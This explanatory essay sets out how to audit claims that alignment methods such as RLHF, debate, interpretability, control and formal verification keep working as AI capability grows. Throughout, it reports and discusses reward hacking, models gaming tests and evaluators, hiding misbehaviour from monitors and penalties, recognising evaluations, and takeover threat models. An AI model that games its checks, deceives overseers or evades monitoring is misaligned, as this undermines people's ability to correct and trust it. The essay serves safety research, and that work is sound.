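# Auditing claims that an alignment agenda keeps working as capabilities grow

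## What it means for an alignment method to keep working

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against those intentions, for instance by giving false information, hiding what it has done or resisting shutdown. Some definitions are narrower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans, limits the term to harm that a system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent. Under this definition, an AI running a power grid has made a mistake, but is not misaligned, if it burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. An example of misalignment is an AI giving answers that it knows are wrong and that are convincing enough to get past human reviewers.

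Capability is how much a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. Researchers track it through stand-ins such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the computing power used in training, or benchmark scores.

Developers build and test alignment methods on current models, but they worry most about the models they expect to have later. So nearly every alignment proposal carries a scaling claim, which says that the method will still work on a more capable AI.

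### Why success on one model may not carry over

Most alignment methods rely at some point on a person who can tell a model's good work from bad. Shah and colleagues expect this to get harder as the capability gap between the AI and its overseer widens. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, writes that his team's best measure of alignment is an automated audit. One model tries to get the model under study to misbehave in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people, and another model grades the transcript. On this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. But the work still depends on people to read transcripts, make training data and check whether the progress is real. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy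 mode". Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that no one can look at or fully trust.

A stronger model may also respond differently to the same training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviours that the feedback rewards by mistake. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more likely to be right. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that penalties have the same problem, because developers who penalise bad behaviour may get models that still seek reward and simply try harder to avoid the penalty. A weak model that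 cannot misbehave unnoticed can avoid the penalty only by behaving well, while a stronger model can also avoid it by hiding its misbehaviour.

Alignment does not necessarily get harder with scale. The blog essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Within one model family, some failures can become more common with scale while others become less common. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a comparison of two image-reading models from the Qwen family. The 72-billion-parameter model had a visual sycophancy rate of 95.3%, against 72.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but it relied on language shortcuts at a rate of only 4.7%, against 27.5%.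 Most such comparisons cover between two and five model sizes, which is weak evidence for any general law. It makes more sense to ask about one method and one kind of failure at a time.

### The research programmes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Developers mainly use it to make today's general-purpose models helpful and harmless. Its best-known side effect is sycophancy, or pandering to the user, which arises because approval is an imperfect sign of quality. The hope for later systems is that good behaviour learned on tasks people can judge will carry over to tasks they can't. That could happen if training naturally favours honest, obedient strategies even when another strategy would earn more reward.

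Debate is an oversight method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can rule correctly on work too hard to check alone. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the family of methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger AI. For now it is mostly a subject of experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates methods that use AI to help people evaluate complex work as having limited reliability, and developers have not disclosed how far they use them to train their most advanced models. A related scheme, in which each generation of models helps to oversee the next, involves different claims about scaling and needs a separate audit.

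Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what the model represents and why it acts as it does. Researchers have shown in a proof of concept that interpretability tools can help evaluators find harmful behaviour, and in 2025 Anthropic began to examine model internals for signs of situational awareness. As of early 2026, these methods were neither common nor known to be competitive with other kinds of evaluation. They could provide evidence that does not depend on the model behaving well while it is being tested. Christiano hopes that related work on finding mechanistic explanations of what a network does could predict when a model will stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

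Control means safeguards intended to prevent serious harm even if the AI is misaligned. Shah and colleagues make it their second line of defence, in case training fails to produce an aligned model. They borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, so the developer restricts its access and monitors its actions. The field is young, and Christiano writes that even people who are optimistic about these techniques typically expect them to break down once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be for that to happen.

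Formal verification aims to produce a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, the result holds however capable the system is, which is a stronger guarantee than any other programme offers. Existing proofs are much more limited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they assume that deployment conditions match testing conditions, have not been tried against many types of adversary, and do not yet scale to large models.

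### Garrabrant's three tests

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *Robustness to Scale* (2018), a post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garrabrant asked that a proposal for an AI keep working as the AI's capabilities change, or at least "fail gracefully". He split this requirement into three tests.

A design is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. We can check this by imagining that the AI fully maximises whatever it is optimising. Garrabrant worries in particular about designs that reward an AI for one thing and add restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect the designers want. Suppose a firm rewards a coding agent for passing a set of tests and bars it from editing them, so that the surest way to pass is to write a working program. A stronger agent might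 work out which answers the tests expect and write a program that returns only those, which would obey the restriction but leave the firm without a working program.

Robustness to scaling down means the design does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts people and takes only actions the predicted people would approve of. This works as planned if the predictions are perfect, but otherwise the errors may multiply as the design stacks many predicted people together, and the system can end up pursuing what looks like a random goal. He doesn't expect a weakened system to succeed, only to fail tolerably.

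A design is robust to relative scale if it does not need its parts to be about equally powerful. For example, one part of a system might suggest plans while another checks them for problems. If the suggester improves faster than the checker, it may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses, and some of the worst plans will then pass.

Adam Shimi, commenting on Garrabrant's post, summarised the first two tests as asking whether the proposal breaks in the limit of optimality and whether it works only in that limit. On his reading, treating the AI as a perfect optimiser is a useful approximation for studying a proposal, and the scaling-down test shows where the approximation could mislead. Shimi doubted that relative scale was as fundamental, arguing that there is no general reason to expect the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially when the same training process produces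 them.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Robustness to Scale* had already discussed this point. One was also unsure about relative scale, because developers can often measure how capable the parts are compared with each other. That commenter's own scheme assumed only that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. Another replied that the two sides of an asymmetric game may improve at different speeds even when developers train both, and the first agreed that asymmetric games were the interesting case. This seems right, and it weakens Shimi's doubt where the alignment programmes most need that doubt to hold. Hiding a flaw and finding one are different skills, so they may improve at different speeds. In debate and much of scalable oversight, the judge is also weaker than the AI by design.

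Scaling down drew less interest at first. One commenter saw little cause for concern as long as developers could verify that a component was well above the level at which the whole system would fail. In Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), Shimi admitted that he had been slow to see the value of the test. He later used it against arguments that some method would be enough if done perfectly. For instance, complete interpretability might expose every dangerous plan before an AI could act on it, but very good interpretability might still miss a crucial one.

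### How far a method has to hold

Garrabrant thought AI was early on a steep curve and its capabilities could increase greatly in a short time, and he was very worried about proposals that were not strongly robust to scale. He also acknowledged that full robustness might be too much to ask, in which case developers would have to knowingly rely on weaker designs and "be careful not to push them too far". A commenter with a background in complex systems cautioned that properties that look independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude.

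A scaling claim needs a capability range, the span of capability over which the method is supposed to work. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) separates two standards that people often confuse. The stricter standard requires a method to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. Under the weaker one, the method only has to work well enough to align a system that can itself reduce the danger, for example by doing alignment research. Leike aims for the weaker standard, and wants to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and trustworthy enough to take on the harder problem of superintelligence. Shah and colleagues also aim for less than the stricter standard, and plan for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale.

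The lower standard is much easier to meet, but someone must still show that the method keeps working until the helpful system is built, and that this system can do the remaining work.

### Why no one can check directly

Models already outdo people at some tasks, but the most important scaling claims concern broadly superhuman systems, which do not exist yet and whose work people could not follow across most fields. Researchers of quite different temperaments agree on this. In Transformer's early 2026 news article *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger says that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem and that present methods have no track record on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on control, found that basic scalable oversight had done better than he expected, but he still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once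 models are far beyond human level.

Every answer is therefore an argument from present evidence, whether that evidence is a trend, an experiment with a weaker model or a theorem. One weakness of this evidence is that a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

The best reason for optimism is that progress comes in steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues in a passage quoted by Transformer that alignment has turned out less hard than people feared, since developers can survive repeated failures and learn from them. Shah and colleagues rely on a similar idea, which they call approximate continuity. If general capability does not jump, developers can test their approach on each new model, checking the scaling claims made about the last one and catching assumptions that fail only at higher capability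 levels.

This works only if failures are visible and leave time for a repair. Martin points out that a method that will later prove insufficient still makes a system look aligned in the short term, so it can produce the same test results as a sound method until it fails. Christiano would not count on failures to show how to fix them. He writes that nothing conceptually surprising needs to change between a model that tries to hack into a website for reward and one that would try to take over a government; similar behaviour just comes from smarter and smarter models. Gradual progress makes scaling claims easier to test, but it can't guarantee that testing will finish before the first serious failure.

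### The four verdicts

An audit of a scaling claim compares what its supporters predicted with what happened at the levels of capability that AI has since reached. It ends in one of four verdicts:

- Held: the method did its job across the whole capability range that the claim covers.
- Held within the tested range: the method did its job at every level where anyone tried it, but the claim extends further.
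- Failed: the method stopped doing its job at some level inside the range.
- Untested: no one has yet run a test that the claim could have failed.

Experiments can never justify a verdict of "held" for a claim that a method works at any level of intelligence, because there is always a higher level to test. Only a proof could do that, and only for systems that satisfy its assumptions. A verdict of "failed" applies to the claim, and the method may still be useful on weaker models. Each claim about RLHF, debate, chains of oversight, interpretability, control and formal verification will get its own verdict, because supporters of a single programme often make several claims and some may hold up better than others. Verdicts are also dated, because a claim that held within the tested range in 2026 can fail on the next model.

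## Stating the claim and finding its assumptions

"This method will scale" is too vague to audit, because almost no result would count against it. Noam Brown's talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* contains a good example. Brown presents slides by another AI researcher, Stephen McAleer, and points out where he disagrees. McAleer thinks small, trustworthy models probably can't keep monitoring large ones, because the large ones will eventually outsmart them. Brown thinks they might, because monitoring is the easier task. Both could be right, since a monitor might keep up with a model ten times its size but not one a thousand times its size. Neither researcher specifies a size ratio, a catch rate or a kind of task, so no experiment could settle the disagreement.

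An audit starts by making the claim specific enough to be proven wrong. An auditor can then ask what kind of argument supports the claim and what that argument assumes.

### The four blanks

A properly stated scaling claim specifies what grows, what must stay true as it grows, the capability range it covers, and what counts as failure.

"More capable" can mean that the model is larger, that training pushes it harder towards a high score (optimisation pressure), that it can finish longer tasks, or that the capability gap between it and its overseer is wider. These don't always change together. A developer can raise optimisation pressure without changing the model's size by training it ten times as long against the same reward model. The capability gap can stay the same while the AI and its overseer both improve, and it can widen without any new AI if the developer switches to a cheaper, weaker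 monitor. So an experiment that varies only model size gives weak evidence about the effects of longer training.

The claim needs to state, in measurable terms, what the method must keep doing as capabilities grow. For a monitor, it needs a limit on false alarms as well as a catch rate, because a monitor could catch everything by flagging everything.

Here is one way to complete the claim that Brown and McAleer disagree about, with numbers invented for illustration:

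- What grows: the length of coding task that an AI agent can finish, while the monitor stays the same.
- What must stay true: the monitor catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts and wrongly flags at most 1% of honest work.
- Capability range: agents that can do tasks of 27 to 167 hours, measured by how long a skilled person would need.
- Failure: at any point in that range, a red team (people who play the attacker) finds a form of sabotage that gets past the monitor more than 5% of the time.

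Brown and McAleer could bet on this version.

An audit should also record how much supporters may change the method between one model and the next. Christiano's "existing methods" include adjusting the tasks and rewards used in training, training the model on documents that describe how it should behave, and prompting another model to watch what deployed systems do. A developer could redo all of that for every new model and still be using existing methods. This is a reasonable way to talk about a research field, but it makes the claim harder to refute, since almost any repair counts as an existing method.

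### What Christiano means by "break down"

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The number looks odd at first, because the same post says modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. It's hard to see how methods that don't work on today's models could keep working on better ones.

Christiano considers methods to have failed only when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. By this definition, methods haven't failed just because a model cheats on its coding tasks, or even hacks into another company's systems. He believes that existing systems won't take over, and that developers could push existing methods much further than they have so far.

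Because Christiano's definition includes the word "competitive", a method also breaks down if it keeps control by giving up most of the model's usefulness. A developer could make nearly any model safe by isolating it and letting it answer only yes or no, but competitors would soon overtake that developer.

The verdict reverses if failure means that models regularly do things their users didn't intend. By that definition, existing methods have already failed, at the bottom of the capability range. Neither definition is wrong. Someone choosing a model to handle a company's accounts should care about ordinary cheating, while someone deciding whether to train a much stronger model should care more about takeover. But because nobody may be able to correct the mistake after a takeover, a claim that defines failure that way also needs an earlier warning sign, such as a model hiding a serious violation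 from a monitor that used to catch that kind of violation.

The 20–30% figure is also easy to misread as the chance of an AI takeover. In the other 70–80% of cases, Christiano thinks existing methods could work in principle, but that developers might still apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. In the 20–30%, a takeover might still be avoided if someone finds a new method in time, or if countries and companies agree not to build AI they can't control. His overall estimate for takeover is similar, which he calls a bit of a coincidence. He offers the 20–30% figure as a guess, with no calculation behind it, so it carries about as much weight as one experienced researcher's judgement.

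### From 27 hours to a working month

A capability range that looks wide can cover only a short period of time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks the model completes half the time. They estimated that leading models in early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

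By November 2026, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Suppose that a safety method has passed its tests on these models, and that its developer will need it for models with a horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. The number of doublings between the two is

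log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6

and 2.6 doublings at 3.6 months each take about nine and a half months. A sixfold extension of the range sounds like a project for later. On this trend, the developer would need it by early September 2027.

The uncertainty is considerable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable: a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is how the example changes under different assumptions:

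| Assumption | Months until a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's figures as reported | 9.5 |
| Doubling time 10% shorter or longer | 8.5 or 10.4 |
| True horizon 2.3 times higher (62 hours) | 5.1 |
| True horizon 2.3 times lower (12 hours) | 13.8 |
| Doubling every seven months, as from 2019 to early 2025 | 18.4 |

Estimates for a single model can be even less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, more than the number between 27 and 167 hours. It was this wide partly because the benchmark had few very long tasks, and METR has since added more. Expectations can also change quickly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but in March she thought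 this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though the comparison is rough because the figure comes from a newer set of tasks.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A safety method that kept working through the first increase has been tested against a smaller gain in capability than "tenfold" suggests.

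The type of task also matters, because METR's headline figures concern work with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and that none was good enough to use. He also describes the writer Ramez Naam's analysis, which used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate horizons on real-world work at an 80% success rate. Naam got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. If a safety method only has to handle open-ended work, its developers may have more than nine months. If they tested the method mainly on tasks with checkable answers, they may also have less evidence than they think.

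AI progress may speed up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Simply halving the nine and a half months would be a mistake, because the 3.6-month doubling time may already include much of this effect. Further acceleration would shorten that doubling time.

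### Four kinds of argument

Once the claim is specific, the next step is to identify the arguments for it. Most arguments for scaling claims take one of four forms or combine several.

A limit argument claims that the method would be safe if training found the best possible solution, and that real training gets close to that solution. Theory can establish the first claim, and experiments can check the second. For debate, the first might be a proof that honesty wins when both players are perfect. The second is harder to establish than it looks, because "close" usually means close in score. If a perfectly honest model has an average score of 1, an otherwise identical model that sabotages one task in a million, scoring 0 on it, averages 0.999999. Such a small difference has little effect on training, even though the second model might cause a disaster. The argument therefore works only if nearly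 optimal models are also safe, or if there is a reason why training would favour the safe ones. Garrabrant's scaling-down test targets this weakness.

A trend argument assumes that a curve will continue. For example, if each new model has been easier to monitor than the last, the next one should be too. But a trend can continue at a different rate. The time horizons METR measures were still growing exponentially in 2026, but their doubling time had fallen by almost half from seven months. Anyone who had planned around the old rate would have expected a given time horizon much too late. A trend argument also assumes that the cause of the trend will persist. If monitoring works because models write out their reasoning, the trend may stop when they no longer need to.

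In a chain argument, people align one model, that model helps them align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten steps all succeed is about 60%. The real odds could be higher if later models repair earlier mistakes, or lower, since a flawed model may pass on its flaw and weaken the check that should have found it.

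Under a more modest, bounded claim, the method will stop working at some level of capability, but developers will stop or switch to another method before they reach it. Many arguments for control take this form. They depend on someone recognising the bound in time, although nobody yet knows where it is. In the working-month example, the developer has nine and a half months to notice that the method is weakening, then build and test a replacement. If the developer can notice only by watching the method fail on a new model, most of that time may already be gone.

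Bounded claims depend on institutions as well as methods, because someone has to stop development at the bound. Christiano expects slowing down would probably gain months or years, not decades, and thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by even four years would be very challenging. He also expects those months to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up much of people's attention. A plan to "pause and fix it" should state who would pause, on what evidence, and what they would do next.

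### Should safety methods improve with compute?

Developers make AI more capable largely by using more computing power, or compute. One popular argument is that safety methods must also improve with compute, or they will fall behind. Some methods might improve this way. For example, a debate might become more reliable when the debaters have longer to argue, and an interpretability tool might explain more of a model's internal activity when researchers train it for longer. The argument echoes the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit growing compute have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

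McAleer's slides make the case for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Developers might do nearly all of this training first and add a little alignment training at the end. But the model might be able to tell the alignment tasks apart from real work, and end up behaving well only on tasks that resemble them. McAleer would rather put alignment into the main training run, and one of his proposals is a robust grader:

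1. The developer collects tasks with known correct answers and trains a grader to recognise when a solution cheats.
2. A second model searches for cheating solutions that the grader accepts.
3. The grader learns from its mistakes, the second model looks for new ones, and they repeat the contest many times.
4. The developer uses the hardened grader to train AI agents, and later to monitor them at work.

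More compute means more rounds, which should leave fewer ways to fool the grader.

This is a useful filter for research ideas, but a method can improve with scale and still fall behind the problem it addresses. Suppose each doubling of compute halves the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor misses, but also triples the number of attempts because agents have become more ambitious. Missed attempts then rise by half with every doubling, and after five doublings there are more than seven times as many, even though the monitor improved at every step. A scaling claim has to compare how fast the method improves with how fast the problem grows, and supporters often report only one of these rates.

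The claim also depends on what the extra compute improves. Using more compute to train against a reward model raises the predicted score, but overoptimisation can make the real quality fall. So the compute argument usually also relies on a limit argument, which says that more compute brings the system closer to something safe. The name "scalable oversight" makes this assumption easy to miss, because a method can have that name even if more compute doesn't improve alignment.

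Not every method has to improve with compute. If Brown is right that monitoring is much easier than doing the work, a small monitor could be good enough for a long time. A valid proof about a system stays valid when more compute becomes available. But supporters of a method that doesn't improve with compute should be able to explain why it won't need to.

### Denying an assumption to see if it matters

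Published arguments rarely include a full list of their assumptions. An auditor can check whether an argument depends on a suspected assumption by supposing it is false and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument doesn't depend on that assumption and there is no need to test it. Otherwise, the assumption needs evidence.

McAleer's case contains one assumption of each kind. He believes that models trained with heavy reinforcement learning pose a new kind of alignment problem, being more goal-directed and harder to align than older chatbots. Brown thinks instead that greater capability amplifies problems such as reward hacking without making them fundamentally different. But he agrees that a small amount of alignment training at the end won't be enough, since the models are more capable either way. The conclusion doesn't depend on whether the problem is new, so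 an auditor doesn't need to settle that question.

The robust grader also depends on the assumption that robustness transfers from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. Its training needs correct answers, because otherwise nobody can tell when it has been fooled, but agents will also do work that has no answer key. Without that transfer, the grader could be almost impossible to fool in mathematics but easy to fool on a business plan or a research proposal. An agent that trains against it would learn to exploit the difference, and the conclusion would no longer follow. Brown names this as a limitation of the approach, though he considers the direction promising. An auditor with time for only one experiment should test this assumption.

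The denial should be realistic. Supposing that logic fails would defeat any argument, so nobody would learn anything from it. It helps to look for assumptions that an informed critic already rejects, and two of these appear in nearly every alignment programme.

### Continuity

Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning they expect general capability to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. They don't assume it will rise smoothly over calendar time, because AI may speed up AI research. In the earlier example, the path from 27 to 167 hours might stay smooth relative to those inputs but take three months instead of nine.

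Shah and colleagues rely on this assumption to argue that they don't need an approach that is robust to arbitrarily capable AI. They add that developers still need foresight, and that safety margins must be wider when improvements are less predictable.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts a "sharp left turn", at which AI systems start to work really well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects that their alignment will not carry over to those areas. If he is right, a long series of good test results could end just when it matters most. Soares summarizes this view there without arguing for it, so he identifies an assumption to test, that alignment will carry over, but doesn't show that it is false.

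Others argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, sets out both positions and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it. This makes sense, because people who check a model's work as it enters a new field can correct its behaviour there too, while a model that works and learns alone for long periods gets no such correction. The review is mostly pessimistic in the end but suggests some approaches that might work. An auditor should include the degree of autonomy in the claim, because evidence from closely supervised models may not apply to independent ones.

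Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into an early period, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals, and a later one, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. All the safe testing takes place in the early period, but the methods have to work in the later one. This gap remains even if capability rises smoothly for decades, because there is still a first time that a failure would be fatal.

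Thus "continuity" assumes both that capability doesn't jump and that lessons from failures people can survive also apply to failures they can't. Soares's left turn threatens both assumptions, but the before-and-after gap threatens only the second. An auditor could therefore accept that capability will grow as smoothly as Shah and colleagues hope and still not have addressed that gap.

The main reply is that progress comes in many small steps, so developers don't have to go straight from stopping a chatbot giving out drug recipes to stopping a takeover. Each model is slightly better than the last and works in slightly more demanding settings, which tests what developers learned from the previous step. If models are becoming more inclined to act covertly, this should show up first as minor deception, then as more serious incidents. Developers would see no warning signs only if a model cared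 so much about takeover, and identified so closely with future models, that it waited quietly for a later generation to act.

Supporters of this reply also object that the gap alone doesn't show that a safety method will fail. Engineers constantly use things in conditions slightly different from those they tested. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that a method will fail after the gap, a critic should name something that changes there and explain why the method depends on it.

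Critics can name several things that may change as capabilities grow. The AI may be smarter than any person, or than humanity as a whole. It may have options that it never had in training, and earlier AIs may have written much of its code. Yudkowsky has illustrated the difficulty by imagining two dozen such changes. Careful researchers see early versions of twelve and foresee another six by thinking hard, which leaves six that no one prepared for. Finding most of the problems may therefore not be enough, although the numbers are invented and the example doesn't establish whether any of the six would be fatal.

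The most serious difficulty is that a misaligned AI may be trying to avoid detection. Let X be the capability level at which such an AI can reliably hide its intentions, and Y the level at which it could take over. If X is higher than Y, developers have a fair chance of catching it while they can still respond. If X is far below Y, they can study only models weaker than X, and their methods have to work up to Y without direct evidence about the models in between. Models just below X are of limited help, because one that stops scheming after a change in training may have become either honest or slightly better at hiding.

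This frames the dispute more usefully than "gradual or sudden". The small-steps reply works only if the distance between X and Y is short, or if misaligned models have some other reason to reveal themselves early. For example, models with different goals might have no reason to wait for one another. Researchers can look for evidence on both points now by training models to hide things and measuring how capable they must be before detection fails.

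The reply also assumes that people act on what they see. People have already seen models game coding tests, and companies kept building stronger models. Growing failures are useful evidence only if someone with the power to slow down treats them as a reason to do so. I would accept, at least as a working guess, that capability grows continuously, but that doesn't justify claiming that developers will get a usable warning.

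### Whether methods fail together

Many safety plans use several methods in layers, so that one can catch what another misses. This is sensible, but how much it helps depends heavily on whether the layers fail for separate reasons.

If three methods each have a 20% chance of failing on some future model, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if there is a 15% chance of a single development that defeats all three at once, and other causes bring each method's total chance of failure to 20%, the chance that all three fail is about 15%, almost nineteen times as high. Tests of each method on its own would look the same in both cases.

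Christiano thinks existing methods have this problem. He sorts most current alignment research into three groups. Researchers in one group study how training shapes a model's behaviour so that they can adjust the training to make good outcomes more likely. Their approaches could all fail if very capable models tend to become "training-gamers", which do whatever training is most likely to reinforce, regardless of how developers set up the details.

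Another group builds monitoring and control systems, or changes training so that it doesn't reward takeover. These approaches are also likely to fail together, because many of them ultimately rely on a person recognising bad behaviour with the help of an AI they can't fully trust. If an AI assistant reports a threat and nobody can tell whether it is real, adding a second assistant whose reports are just as hard to check may not help much.

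The remaining group tries to detect misalignment, through better evaluations or through interpretability. Developers need both detection and a working fix. Once they know that a model is misaligned, they mostly have to go back to better training or tighter control, and those may be the methods that have just failed. Christiano treats the most ambitious interpretability research as an exception to this grouping, along with his own related work at ARC, which he regards as a backup in case everything else fails.

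None of this proves that the methods will fail together. Christiano describes ways they could, and his 20–30% estimate leaves a good chance that they won't break down at all. But anyone who multiplies the small probabilities together is assuming that the failures are independent, and should have to defend that assumption.

Auditors can check in two ways whether methods are likely to fail together. First, they can write out the assumptions behind each method and look for repeats, such as "a person can recognise sabotage when shown it". Methods that share a doubtful assumption should count as one layer of defence against the possibility that it is false. Second, auditors can attack several methods at once. If a monitor misses 5% of all attacks but 40% of those that also fool an interpretability tool, the two already tend to fail on the same attacks, and both miss an attack eight times as often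 as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict.

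## Testing the evidence for a scaling claim

Once an auditor has a specific claim and a list of its assumptions, they have to judge the evidence, which is usually a graph, a benchmark score or a test in which nothing went wrong. Six checks catch the most common errors.

### Check 1: Was the curve fitted on one range and tested on another?

Researchers can nearly always find a curve that fits the points they already have. The curve becomes good evidence beyond those points only when they use it to predict results in a new range and then check the predictions. This check catches patterns that exist only in the original sample. Leo Gao and colleagues did this when they used the effects of lighter optimisation against a reward model to predict those of heavier optimisation. For a claim about model size, researchers would fit the curve on smaller models and test it on larger ones.

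Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, they used probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They reported that the scores rose with model size along a power law and said this would allow forecasts for larger models. But they fitted the trend to all 15 models and didn't test a forecast on any others. They also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis. Awareness in those models didn't rise with size, and the researchers suspected that the models had seen test data during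 training.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added back the Qwen models that had been excluded. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Two tests showed no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark. The original trend may still hold for the model families in which it was found, but it doesn't hold for all families.

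Small samples cause similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves. The rank correlation was −0.64 (−1 means opposite orders and +1 means identical ones). With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A trend across half a dozen models is therefore very weak evidence until someone repeats it on different models.

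### Check 2: Does the measure track the goal?

This check catches progress on something that is easier to count than the property the claim is about. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses. The safest model on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest in the sample. It may have done well partly because it couldn't finish the tasks. If so, its safety score would fall as it became more capable, even if its willingness to do harm stayed the same.

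The opposite can happen too. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, point out that this score combines two quantities:

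Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference between their Brier scores, 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), comes entirely from accuracy. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. Someone who tracked only the Brier score would conclude that calibration improves with scale, when most of the improvement is in accuracy.

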